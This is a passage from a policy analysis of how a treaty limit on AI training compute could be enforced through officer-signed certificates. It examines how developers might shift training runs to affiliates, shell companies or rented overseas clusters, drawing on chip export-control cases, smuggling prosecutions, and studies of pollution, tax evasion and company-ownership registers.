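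The November rule, which formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, has started a similar argument about the legal status of earlier remote-access arrangements. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions on this point "contestable". A company can dispute a licence afterwards, but an officer who has signed a certificate under criminal penalty cannot change it to match a later interpretation. A treaty would therefore have to define its terms before any officer signs a certificate.

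To find a customer's ultimate parent under this test, a supplier must still decide who controls the customer, which brings back the disputes over J's vetoes and P's 49% of F. The inquiry is shorter, though, because the supplier needs to identify only the company at the top and not every company below it.

### Manus moves to Singapore

A company can also move its headquarters. Butterfly Effect, a start-up founded in China, developed Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research and coding. After the agent's launch in March 2025 attracted worldwide attention, the company moved its headquarters to Singapore and cut most of its staff in China. In December, Meta agreed to buy the company, reportedly for more than $2 billion.

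If an American chip supplier had asked where the company was headquartered, the move would have changed the answer from China to Singapore within a few months. Meta's purchase would then have put the ultimate parent in California. But China's commerce ministry said in January 2026 that it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment, and in April the National Development and Reform Commission prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to unwind it.

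Manus is an imperfect test case for a training limit, because it ran largely on models that other companies had trained. Companies also have ordinary reasons to leave China for Singapore, including access to American investors and customers. But the case shows how two governments can disagree about which country a developer belongs to. Under a treaty, both might demand a certificate from the developer, or each might expect the other to do so.

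The headquarters test also gives companies a reason to come under an American parent. The November rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies whose ultimate parent is American if certain reports are filed. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). A data-centre operator in Malaysia would therefore gain from acquiring an American parent, and officials would have to check whether that parent really ran any operations.

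A treaty could reduce the benefit a developer gets from moving its headquarters by counting it as based anywhere it had its headquarters in the previous five years, the period New York uses for disclosure of past owners. It could also require a certificate wherever the chips or the engineers are. That would produce some duplicates, which an agency can deal with more easily than a missing certificate.

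### Proving who the user is

A data centre operator knows who signed the contract, who pays and which accounts log in, but may not know who funds the customer. Cloud companies also sell through resellers, so the operator may see only a reseller's name. The American rule's term "indirect access" legally covers such a chain, but someone still has to trace it.

Training leaves some evidence of its real user, such as who supplied the code and data, who decided when to stop, and who received the finished model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). An inspector with access to the site could ask where the weights went. A start-up that trained a model for P would have to deliver it somehow, but it could do so by giving P's staff access to a copy on the start-up's own servers.

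The word "for" is also hard to apply to legitimate deals. Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, provided much of its computing and received rights to use its models. If computing is "for" anyone who pays for it and can use the result, Microsoft's certificate would have had to include much of OpenAI's training. The double counting would be harmless, as with joint ventures, but Microsoft's signer would have to vouch for a laboratory that Microsoft did not run.

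A narrower definition could treat a run as done for a company if that company chose what to train, directed the work, or received the weights before other customers could. Investors who only buy shares would then have nothing to list. P could still try to pass as one of them, but it would have to give up early access to the model.

### The worked example under a computing certificate

With P's officer now signing the certificate that lists computing, P's lease brings F and J back into the count.

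| Company | Whose computing it appears to be | What connects it to P | Operations on P's certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | F's, at D's data centre | P leases all of D's capacity | 0.9 × 10^26 |
| J | J's, at the same data centre | The same lease, and the model came from F | 0.9 × 10^26 on the same model |
| D | It supplies computing and trains nothing | Its site appears in P's schedule | None of its own |
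| N | N's, on rented computers elsewhere | Nothing on paper | 2 × 10^26 on a second model, if someone traces the rental to P |

D provided all of this computing to P, which passed it on to F and J. The model has received 1.8 × 10^26 operations, regardless of which company ran each half, so P's officer cannot truthfully sign. Selling 11% of F does not help P this time, because the lease stays in P's name.

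P could next take its name off the lease and have D rent directly to F and J, with P holding only 49% of F and 40% of J. The certificate would then have to cover the two companies' operations only if they were done "for" P, which they are if P receives the finished model or chose what the companies would train. An inspector will have trouble getting evidence of this if only F and J hold it, in a non-party state.

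N is easier to notice under this view than under the other three. A run of 2 × 10^26 operations would occupy about 32,000 H100s for six months. At $2 per chip per hour, the rental would cost about $280 million, which would be unusual for a start-up with no revenue. If the data centre is in a member state and has to report its large customers, the agency will see that N has passed the limit without authorization, even if N files nothing and no matter who is behind it.

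Adding the run to P's certificate is harder. The data centre's records show no one beyond N, and P's own accounts may record the $280 million as a loan. P's officer would be lying only if they knew what the money was used for, or knew enough that a court would treat their failure to ask as knowledge.

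## Do companies move restricted work into affiliates?

A certificate that covers more than a single company takes extra work, which is justified only if developers would otherwise move training into affiliates that a single-company certificate doesn't cover. Companies have used affiliates this way in other fields. Halliburton, the American oil-services company, worked in Iran through a foreign subsidiary while US sanctions barred the parent from doing so. But one well-known case doesn't show how common the practice is, or whether AI developers would do the same.

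No developer has yet faced a treaty limit on training. The closest AI evidence comes from US export controls, which have restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since 2022 and led some Chinese developers to train models abroad. Economists have also measured how polluters and tax evaders respond when a rule covers some companies or countries but not others.

### Chinese models trained abroad

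In July 2026 the Beijing developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had trained its model on a cluster of Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand to get around the export controls. These chips belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which President Trump has refused to let the company sell to China. The US government also accuses Moonshot of buying Blackwell systems, according to *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026).

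Buying the systems for use in China without a licence would have broken US law, but renting them in Thailand generally would not have, because the remote-access rule was not yet in force. The accusation is weak evidence because Kratsios had not coordinated the post with the Commerce Department, which enforces the controls, and no court appears to have tested the accusation.

Chinese developers rented computing abroad often enough that the practice had a nickname, roughly "train outside, run inside". Data-centre professionals told the Chinese business magazine Caijing in August 2026 that developers trained models overseas, since training needs the most computing, and ran the finished models at home. The article, *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, described three ways to break US law while doing this: a company on an American blacklist could rent controlled computing without a licence, a customer could hide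 its real controller behind an offshore shell or give the provider false documents, or someone could ship the chips into China.

Chinese companies were already using chips abroad through other companies by 2025. That year SemiAnalysis, a chip industry newsletter, described how ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, used chips outside China through cloud companies. Also in 2025, the Shanghai company INF Tech gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought and installed at a site in Jakarta.

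These cases show that developers will move computing across borders when a rule makes it hard to get at home. They are weaker evidence that developers will move work to another company. If Moonshot's engineers logged in from Beijing and trained Kimi K3 in Thailand, then Moonshot trained it, and the Thai company only supplied the machines. Under a treaty limit, even a certificate that covered only Moonshot would have to include that run, and an officer who knowingly left it out would be lying.

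In June 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that a Chinese business was renting Nvidia servers at a data centre in Malaysia, and that its engineers had flown there with suitcases full of hard drives holding the training data. The business had first signed the rental agreement through a subsidiary in Singapore. When scrutiny in Singapore increased, the data centre asked it to use a different company, so it registered one in Malaysia with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as the parent.

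That arrangement resembles N in the worked example, although remote rental was lawful at the time and nothing in the chain was necessarily false. The new company changed the names on the contract, but the same people continued to do the same work. If a certificate had covered only the Chinese business, its officer could have argued that the Malaysian company was now training the model.

### Megaspeed and Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary

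Chinese demand for overseas computing made some little-known suppliers very large. Megaspeed International, based in Singapore, buys Nvidia hardware and rents out its computing power from data centres in South-East Asia. In three years it went from an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese gaming company to one of Asia's biggest chip buyers, according to a CNN report summarized in Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026). Bloomberg (2026) reports that Alice Huang founded the business in 2023 and that Nvidia approved it within four days of its creation.

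Reuters reviewed records of 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, covering $13.3 billion of contracts for Nvidia hardware that the United States restricts for China, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026; the headline sum is in Singapore dollars). Some of the largest transactions involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. One added 440 Blackwell systems, worth $1.52 billion, to Apex's agreement with Megaspeed. The systems were to stay in overseas data centres, where customers could use them remotely.

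At about $3.5 million each, these systems were probably racks of 72 chips. If so, the order would cover about 31,700 chips, which could perform 10^26 operations in roughly 40 days at 40% of their rated speed. One contract signed by a subsidiary can therefore supply enough computing to cross the treaty limit in the worked example.

The records do not identify who used the computing or show any hardware reaching China. Apex's part looks like ordinary use of a subsidiary to sign contracts abroad. Alibaba could lawfully have rented the same capacity in its own name, so it had no obvious legal need to hide behind Apex, and businesses often use a local company for billing and tax. Under a treaty, a group certificate from Alibaba would have to include any training Apex did. Whether a certificate for the parent alone had to include that training would depend on whether Alibaba's staff or Apex's ran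 it, which the contracts do not specify.

Officials suspect diversion of chips, which is more serious than rental. The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, and in June 2025 its agents visited a site with Singaporean police and interviewed Huang. In November 2026 it put Megaspeed, Apex and five related or similar companies on the Entity List because of a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips to unauthorized users. It had to name each company separately because the Affiliates Rule was suspended. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the listing rule does not allege a proven diversion, and found no report of criminal charges. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips, and Megaspeed has denied breaking the law.

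Journalists have found circumstantial evidence. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reports that at a technology park in Malaysia, US officials found unopened boxes of Nvidia products that Megaspeed had ordered. Someone may have planned to ship the chips onward, or the building may not have been ready. Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang, but that doesn't establish that the chips came from Megaspeed.

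Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the authorities had investigated Huang earlier and found no basis to go further because the chips had only passed through Singapore on the way to other countries, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). He added that an inquiry into Megaspeed was continuing.

### Smuggling charges and false paperwork

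Some suppliers have allegedly used shell companies to move the chips themselves. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two others with conspiring to smuggle about $2.5 billion of Nvidia-equipped servers to China through shell companies in South-East Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *After $2.5 billion Supermicro smuggling bust, Nvidia CEO urges company to fix*. Prosecutors also described a "rotating cast" of brokers. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who identified the main intermediary as a Bangkok company behind Thailand's national AI effort and named Alibaba as one of several end customers.

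A Singaporean case comes closer to officer certification because it concerns what buyers told their suppliers. In February 2025, prosecutors there charged three men with fraud for allegedly deceiving server makers about where the machines would end up. The inquiry began with an anonymous tip, not a request from another government, according to Fortune (2025).

In Texas, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling. The Justice Department said they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, using false shipping papers that hid the goods' nature and destination. By December, two other businessmen were in custody over the same alleged smuggling network, according to Axios' *DOJ* (2025).

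| Case | Conduct reported or alleged | Legal position | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot in Thailand | Trained a model on rented chips | Rental generally lawful before 19 November 2026 | A White House official's accusation |
| Apex and Megaspeed | Reserved computing outside China | Rental generally lawful; diverting chips to China would not be | Contracts in internal records; diversion is only suspected |
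| Super Micro | Sent servers to China through shell companies | Unlawful if true | Criminal charges |
| Singapore server case | Misled suppliers about the destination | Unlawful if true | Criminal charges |
| Hao Global | Exported chips under false papers | Unlawful | Guilty pleas |

Hao Global is the only case in the table where someone has admitted to hiding the destination of chips. Hsu and the people charged in Singapore were traders, not officers of an AI developer. The Singapore defendants allegedly lied about particular shipments, from which they stood to earn money quickly. A developer's chief technology officer who signs an annual certificate would have a salary, a reputation and probably a large shareholding to lose.

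The cases are therefore weak evidence of how often officers would sign false certificates. Nobody had asked Moonshot's or Alibaba's officers to certify where their companies trained models, so there are no statements to examine. The prosecutions are also a poor guide to how common smuggling is, because successful smuggling doesn't appear in the record.

The alleged smuggling would reduce the need to relocate in some cases. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report that Moonshot signed a deal to rent 32 servers with banned Nvidia B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are genuine, Moonshot had access to the chips in China and no reason to send the work abroad.

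### The rush before the November rule

Moonshot's actions in the weeks before the remote-access rule show how one developer responded to a restriction it expected. In early November 2026, it was reportedly looking for Nvidia capacity in Europe through neoclouds, companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, according to Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*. It mainly wanted to run finished models but also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

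A major Chinese cloud provider also discussed whether to secure overseas capacity, and smaller laboratories considered approaching suppliers in South-East Asia, according to three unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026). The companies feared that the controversy over Huang's links with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would push Washington to close the gap.

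The US government announced the rule the following week. Moonshot then dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips at an Indonesian data centre, according to two people cited in The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At $2 per H100-hour, $150 million would pay for slightly more than 10^26 operations, so the deal might have covered one run at the limit in the worked example.

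The cancellation is some evidence that a duty on the supplier can stop a large deal quickly, even when the customer is beyond the reach of American courts. But it doesn't show that the training stopped, and two weeks of reports are too few to tell. Moonshot could look for smaller sites below the licensing threshold, use chips in China, or rent through a company with no visible link to it.

A treaty would probably take longer to negotiate than this rule took to write, and developers would know about it in advance. They could sign long leases, sell stakes in subsidiaries or move staff into new companies before anyone had to certify anything. This is a reason to make the first certificate cover a period that starts before the treaty takes effect.

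### Pollution by protected subsidiaries

Studies of pollution address the question of affiliates more directly, because they can compare many companies before and after a legal change. Until 1998, federal courts in different parts of the United States disagreed about when a parent had to pay for a subsidiary's pollution. The Supreme Court's *Bestfoods* ruling that year imposed one rule, which gave parents new protection in some regions and changed little in others. In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), Pat Akey and Ian Appel compared toxic emissions from subsidiaries' plants in the two sets of regions, before and after the ruling.

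Emissions rose by 5% to 9% where parent companies had gained protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. The plants were investing less in equipment and processes that reduce pollution and did not seem to be producing more, which suggests that the protection had made parents less willing to pay for prevention.

For AI, the study shows that the legal boundary between parent and subsidiary affects what the subsidiary does, even if the parent creates no new company. If the law stopped holding P responsible for training by F, which P already owns, P might let F train more. The size of the effect transfers less well, because emissions can rise by 5% at hundreds of plants, while a frontier developer makes a few large decisions about training runs. The estimate also covers only plants that companies had to report to the Environmental Protection Agency, so it would miss a plant that left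 the reporting system.

In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins compared industries with different levels of hazard and estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the US economy by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. American courts had made it easier for workers and neighbours to sue over diseases that appear decades after exposure. A large company could limit its liability by leaving dangerous work to small firms with few assets, which would be bankrupt or gone when the claims arrived.

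The effect is large, but it may have other explanations. Industries that exposed workers to dangerous substances may have attracted small firms for reasons unrelated to lawsuits, such as new technology or specialized customers. Firm counts also don't show whether a large company spun off a small one or an independent entrepreneur started it and won the work. This difference matters for certification because a group certificate covers a spun-off company only if the parent kept control.

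Criminal penalties on the signer would weaken the incentive that Ringleb and Wiggins studied. Small firms were attractive because they could not pay damages, but that would not protect a signer who faces prison. A developer would gain from using a small company only if that company's officer was abroad, hard to identify or willing to risk prison.

### Moving factories abroad

Rema Hanna's *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (2010) examines how US-based multinationals responded to the Clean Air Act Amendments, using data from 1966 to 1999. The amendments imposed stricter rules on plants in American counties with dirtier air, so some companies faced much more regulation than others. Hanna found that the amendments led the regulated firms to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. This is a clear example of companies moving work to foreign affiliates, and all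 of it could be lawful.

However, the companies did not move disproportionately to developing countries, which suggests they were not simply looking for the weakest rules. Skilled workers, customers and reliable power presumably mattered too. A developer choosing where to put a cluster has similar needs, so there is reason to doubt that training would go first to the non-party states with the least oversight.

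Other research finds little movement. *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005), by Josh Ederington, Arik Levinson and Jenny Minier, tried to explain why so many economists had failed to detect an effect of environmental rules on trade. For most industries, pollution control was too small a share of total costs to matter. The industries that spent the most on it were also the hardest to move, for reasons such as heavy plants and expensive transport.

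Their explanation, that companies move when a rule costs them a lot and moving costs them little, can be applied to AI. A binding cap on training would cost a leading developer far more than a pollution filter costs a typical factory, because it would forbid the company's next product. The remaining question is where a training run falls between money, which costs very little to move, and a steel mill, which costs a great deal.

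### Moving money after disclosure laws

Tax evaders can change the country or the named owner of an account in days. In *Tax Evasion and Swiss Bank Deposits* (2014), Niels Johannesen measured how fast they responded to a European reform that, from July 2005, made Swiss banks withhold tax on interest paid to individuals living in the European Union. In the two quarters around the start of the tax, EU residents' deposits fell by 30% to 40% relative to those of depositors from elsewhere, who were not subject to it.

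The evidence suggested that few of these depositors took their money home. Some moved it to other offshore centres, and some kept it in the same kind of bank account but transferred formal ownership to offshore companies, which the tax did not cover. These ownership transfers are probably the closest large-scale parallel to a developer that moves a training run into a shell company because the certificate covers only named persons.

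FATCA produced a smaller but still visible response. Lisa De Simone, Rebecca Lester and Kevin Markle studied it in *Transparency and Tax Evasion* (2020). An American who hides money in a tax haven may invest it back in US shares, and official statistics then record the investment as coming from the haven. After FATCA took effect, investment in US shares from havens fell by an average of between $7.8 billion and $15.3 billion. Total investment out of financial accounts in havens fell by between $56.6 billion and $78.0 billion.

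The owners of some of that money probably began reporting it. But De Simone, Lester and Markle also found signs of more investment in homes and art, which banks did not have to report under FATCA, and more Americans gave up their citizenship. The data cover flows between countries and do not identify the investors, so the study cannot show how much of the fall came from people who complied, bought property, or left for other reasons.

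The Common Reporting Standard, which the OECD developed after FATCA, requires participating countries to exchange information about each other's residents automatically. Elisa Casi, Christoph Spengel and Barbara Stage tested its early effects in *Cross-border Tax Evasion after the Common Reporting Standard* (2020), using deposit statistics from the Bank for International Settlements. They found that deposits held in offshore centres by residents of other countries fell by about 11.5%.

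The United States, which never joined the standard, seemed to become a more attractive place to hide money. *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) had found the same pattern among smaller havens. When havens signed agreements to share information on request, depositors mostly moved their money to havens that had no agreement with their home country. A treaty on AI would face this problem if a rich country with plenty of chips stayed out.

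Deposit statistics generally record the immediate owner of an account, so if a German resident moves an account into the name of a Panamanian company, it no longer counts as German. Part of the 11.5% fall could therefore reflect concealment rather than compliance.

*Taxing Hidden Wealth* (2020), by Johannesen, Patrick Langetieg and colleagues, has better data on individuals and gives a more encouraging picture. It uses American tax records to follow the crackdown on offshore accounts that began in 2008, and estimates that the crackdown led about 50,000 people to disclose accounts worth around $100 billion in total. Many people who could have moved their money again evidently chose to report it.

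These studies estimate average responses, and tax authorities can accept a rule that catches most of the money. But a modest rate of evasion could defeat a treaty meant to prevent even one dangerous model. If each of 20 developers independently had a 5% chance of moving a forbidden training run outside its certificate, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 64%.

### How hard is a training run to move?

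The obstacles to moving a large training run abroad are mostly physical. The first is getting the chips, because the few companies that sell them can refuse a buyer. In 2026, Nvidia drew up a new list of approved customers in parts of Asia, and its stricter checks excluded more than half of its previous buyers there, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia builds a white list*. Tax evaders have no equivalent problem, because thousands of banks accept deposits.

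Staffing could also slow a move. Few engineers can keep a run on that scale working, and some of them would refuse to relocate to a non-party state or work for an unfamiliar company. A large team also includes many potential witnesses.

Remote access removes much of this difficulty, because a developer can keep its engineers at home and rent an existing cluster, as Chinese companies did in Malaysia and Thailand. Caijing cites an estimate that contracted data-centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, grew from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300 megawatts. The run of 10^26 operations described earlier needs about 40 megawatts, less than 2% of the later figure.

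The trained model is easy to bring home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could send that in under 40 minutes. Training data can be much larger, which is presumably why the engineers in the Journal's account carried it by hand, but it still fits in luggage.

Moving the run to another company is even easier. P could leave the chips, engineers and data where they are, transfer the employment contracts and the lease to F, and have F start the run. The cost would be legal fees and perhaps some tax. Limits on chips and power protect a treaty against relocation abroad, but they give almost no protection against a transfer between companies on the same site.

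How a rule is written also influences which route a developer takes. American export controls depend on who the buyer's ultimate parent is, so a foreign subsidiary did little to help a Chinese company buy chips. Developers could still rent chips from unrelated companies, and they did. A compliance certificate that named only the parent would make subsidiaries attractive again. Few of the known training cases involve affiliates, but this may be due to the export rules more than any reluctance to use affiliates.

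The disputed Moonshot contract illustrates how little hardware a company would need to reach a low compute limit. If each of the 32 servers held the usual eight chips, the order came to 256 chips. At 40% of their rated speed, those chips would need about 14 years to perform 10^26 operations, but only about 50 days to reach the 10^24 ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose.

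## Can hidden affiliates and owners be found?

Moving a training run into another company gets around a group certificate, or a count of ownership shares, only while the link between the two companies stays hidden. An inspector can look for that link by asking the firm that registered the company, searching an ownership register, tracing payments and chips, or finding an employee who will talk. Occasionally a leak reveals it.

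### Asking the firms that sell companies

Someone who wants a company in another country usually buys it from a corporate service provider, a firm that files the papers and often supplies a director. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, requires that authorities be able to find out who really owns a company. In practice, this often depends on whether the provider asked the customer for identification.

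In *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers to test whether firms that set up companies ask for proof of identity. They invented 21 consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. Nearly half of the firms were American. Each consultant wanted a company to limit his liability, cut his taxes and keep his business confidential, and nearly all asked what identity documents they would have to send. The researchers randomly assigned versions of the email so that they could attribute differences in the replies to the wording.

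The table gives the results for the main versions. Almost all the providers were outside the United States. The percentages are shares of all emails sent, including unanswered ones.

| Version of the email | Offered a company without any identity document | Asked for certified photo identification |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: consultant from a small, rich country with little corruption, such as Denmark | 8.7% | 18.9% |
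| Consultant from a very corrupt country who works in government procurement | 8.9% | 15.2% |
| Citizen of a country associated with terrorism who works for a Muslim charity in Saudi Arabia | 5.4% | 15.3% |
| Baseline, plus a statement that the FATF requires identification | 9.0% | 16.9% |
| Baseline, plus the FATF rule and a mention of penalties | 7.6% | 15.9% |
| Baseline, plus an offer to pay extra for confidentiality | 6.0% | 14.2% |

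Across all countries and versions, the provider asked for no identity documents in 22% of the replies. In another 26%, the provider asked for some identification but not for a certified copy of a photo document, the standard the researchers considered proper. In the rest, the provider either met that standard or refused the business.

More than half of the emails got no reply. Some providers might have stayed silent out of caution, so the researchers wrote again to those that had never answered, asking only whether they were still in business. More than 90% ignored that email too, so caution probably explains little of the silence.

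The FATF advises providers to look harder at risky customers, which should have made them wary of the procurement consultant. But they offered him an anonymous company about as often as they offered one to the Dane, and they asked him for certified documents less often. The supposed charity worker had more trouble. Explaining the FATF rule to providers made almost no difference, so ignorance of the rule was not the main problem. In a separate American sample, however, mentioning that the Internal Revenue Service enforces disclosure cut offers of anonymous companies from 11.1% to 7.6% of emails, so providers seem to respond more to an authority that might punish them.

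Providers in tax havens were much less likely to make anonymous offers than those in rich countries. On average, a customer would have had to approach about 25 providers in havens to get one, compared with 12 in developing countries and 8 in the rich countries of the OECD. No provider in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas made one. In the American sample, 41.5% of the providers who replied asked for no documents, and only ten of the 1,722 providers met the full standard. An inspector trying to trace N might therefore learn more from a provider in Jersey than from one in Delaware.

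The researchers stopped before buying anything, so some providers might have asked for documents later. A second round in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of stricter rules, showed no visible improvement. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that offers requiring no identity document rose from 8.7% to 10% of emails, while requests for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The paper calls the comparison tentative because the pool of providers had changed.

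Even a careful provider learns only the identity of the person whose passport it copies, and that person may be a nominee. In December 2009, a search of a plane in Bangkok uncovered North Korean weapons bound for Iran. A New Zealand shell company had leased the plane, and New Zealand law required it to name only a nominee director. Findley and colleagues reported in their 2014 book on the project that the people behind the deal were still unknown. *Signatures for Sale*, by Nielson and Sharman, describes nominees as a major weakness in company transparency that policy makers have underestimated. N's owner on paper is a real person with a real passport, so he would pass the identity check that many providers skipped.

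### What ownership registers have delivered

An ownership register requires companies to name the people who own or control them. In 2016 the United Kingdom became the first G20 country with a central public register of this kind. The *Post-Implementation Review of the People with Significant Control Register* (2019), by the government's business department, BEIS, concluded that the register had met, or was on the way to meeting, four of its five aims. More than 99% of the companies and partnerships covered had filed. The review found no evidence either way on the fifth aim, reducing crime and improving corporate behaviour.

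The high filing rate is weak evidence of accuracy, because Companies House, the registry, did not check the names. One registered owner was a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". *Post Implementation Review of the People with Significant Control Register* (2019), an opinion from the independent Regulatory Policy Committee, noted that some users turned to sources with more reliable data. Campaign groups, though, believed the register had made their investigations quicker and cheaper.

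Several of these groups have searched the register for signs of hidden owners. Global Witness' *UK faces serious corruption and money laundering risks* counted 6,711 companies whose declared owner controlled more than 100 companies, which suggests a nominee, and 487 that belonged to circular structures in which a company appeared to own itself. Jofre and Knobel (2025), in *Insights from the UK’s People with Significant Control register*, found one person listed as the owner of 1,296 entities, and no individual owner named for about 20% of entities. The 20% figure overstates the problem, because a British company may lawfully name another British company as its owner if that company has its own entry, as Open Ownership's *Insights from the United Kingdom’s People with Significant Control register* explains.

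A British company generally cannot lawfully name an unlisted foreign company as its owner in the companies register. Tax Policy Associates' *50,000 UK companies are unlawfully hiding their true owners* (2025) found about 50,000 that had named a foreign company, and argued that the vast majority were breaking the law. Many had probably misunderstood the rules, since the registry's website accepted the entries. Prosecutors brought 43 cases under the ownership rules in 2016 and none in 2022.

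Supporters of public registers find the same studies encouraging, because outsiders could not have found these anomalies without open data. Open Ownership's *Early impacts of public beneficial ownership registers* cites more than 9.4 billion searches in 2019. Critics answer that an unverified register mostly records what honest owners are willing to declare. Both points are accurate, but heavy use of a register is weak evidence that it catches people who lie.

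Since 18 November 2025, Britain has required new company directors and controlling owners to prove their identity, and existing ones have had to follow in stages. A year later, about 90% of live companies had complied, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). But Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House’s identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026) reports that 183,000 controlling shareholders were in default in May 2026, that fines are capped at £2,000, and that the government had set no date for including limited partnerships and corporate directors.

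Identity verification will remove invented names. It will also help against mass registration. Companies House's *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026) describes three linked firms that supported more than 11,000 British companies for mainly Chinese clients without any anti-money-laundering checks. But verification shows only that the declared owner is a real person, so a nominee can pass it. N would gain a confirmed name, which gives an inspector someone to question and, if that person lied, to prosecute.

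The same report describes a stronger way to make foreign companies that own British land declare their owners. Those that have not done so cannot easily sell, lease or borrow against their property. Some 33,140 companies had registered by March 2026. A treaty could similarly forbid data centres to rent large chip clusters to any company that had not declared who owns it and who pays for its training.

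### Who may look, and where

In November 2022, the EU Court of Justice struck down a rule that opened ownership registers to anyone, according to its press release on the judgment, *Anti-money-laundering directive* (2022). The judges accepted that fighting money laundering can justify serious intrusions on privacy, but they found this one disproportionate. An earlier system had limited access to authorities, certain other bodies and people with a legitimate interest, and the judges found that the benefits of wider access did not make up for the extra intrusion.

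Several countries, including Ireland, then suspended access to their registers, according to William Fry's *CJEU judgment protects the privacy of beneficial owners*. A 2024 directive restored a right of access for people with a legitimate interest, including journalists and campaigners who work on financial crime, and gave governments until July 2026 to apply it. Treaty inspectors would normally count as authorities, so the judgment need not stop them from using the registers. But they would lose some of the outside help that exposed the British anomalies, because a rival developer or a curious engineer might struggle to prove a legitimate interest.

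More countries now have ownership records that an inspector could consult. The Tax Justice Network counted ownership-registration laws in 34 of 112 jurisdictions in 2018 and in 79 by 2022, according to Comsure's repost, *2022 Tax Justice Network beneficial ownership registration report*. But the FATF reported in 2022 that about half of the countries it assessed had adequate laws on company ownership, and only about one in ten applied them effectively. In 2025 the United States exempted its own companies from reporting their owners.

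Governments can also share ownership registers that are closed to the public. British police and tax investigators can request ownership data from Crown Dependencies such as Jersey and from several overseas territories. The UK government's *Statutory review of the implementation of the exchange of notes* counted 296 requests in the first 18 months, against records on more than half a million entities, and the agencies called the system extremely useful. This arrangement would suit a treaty because it gives inspectors quick answers without publishing anything, but inspectors must already suspect a particular company before they can ask about it.

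### Leaks

Leaks can reveal companies that nobody had thought to ask about. In April 2016 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) and its partners published the Panama Papers, based on 11.5 million documents from the Panamanian law firm Mossack Fonseca. The files covered about 214,000 offshore entities and included information that registers lack, such as emails in which clients and lawyers discussed who was really in charge.

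One client, Harald Joachim von der Goltz, hid money from the US tax authorities in shell companies and named his elderly mother, who lived in Guatemala, as their owner. As a non-American, she owed no US tax on it. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to four years in 2020. His method resembles P's use of a former employee. The case shows that prosecutors can expose such an arrangement when they have the correspondence.

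Courts may still reject leaked material. In 2024 a Panamanian judge acquitted 28 people of money laundering in the main local case, including the firm's co-founder Jürgen Mossack, partly because of doubts about how the authorities had collected the data from the firm's servers. A treaty agency would do better to treat a leak as a tip and obtain the records again by legal order.

Leaks are also unpredictable and expose the clients of whichever firm lost its files. The Panama Papers included documents dating back to the 1970s, so some secrets had lasted for decades, but P needs to hide a training run for only a few months.

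### Payments and chip purchases

Banks also have to identify their customers, so they might catch a shell company that its provider did not. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) tested this in *Banking bad?* by sending more than 12,000 emails asking banks and intermediaries for corporate accounts. The result was similar, as those that replied were largely insensitive to the risk a customer posed. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) describes them as still accepting customers who might be at high risk for financial crime.

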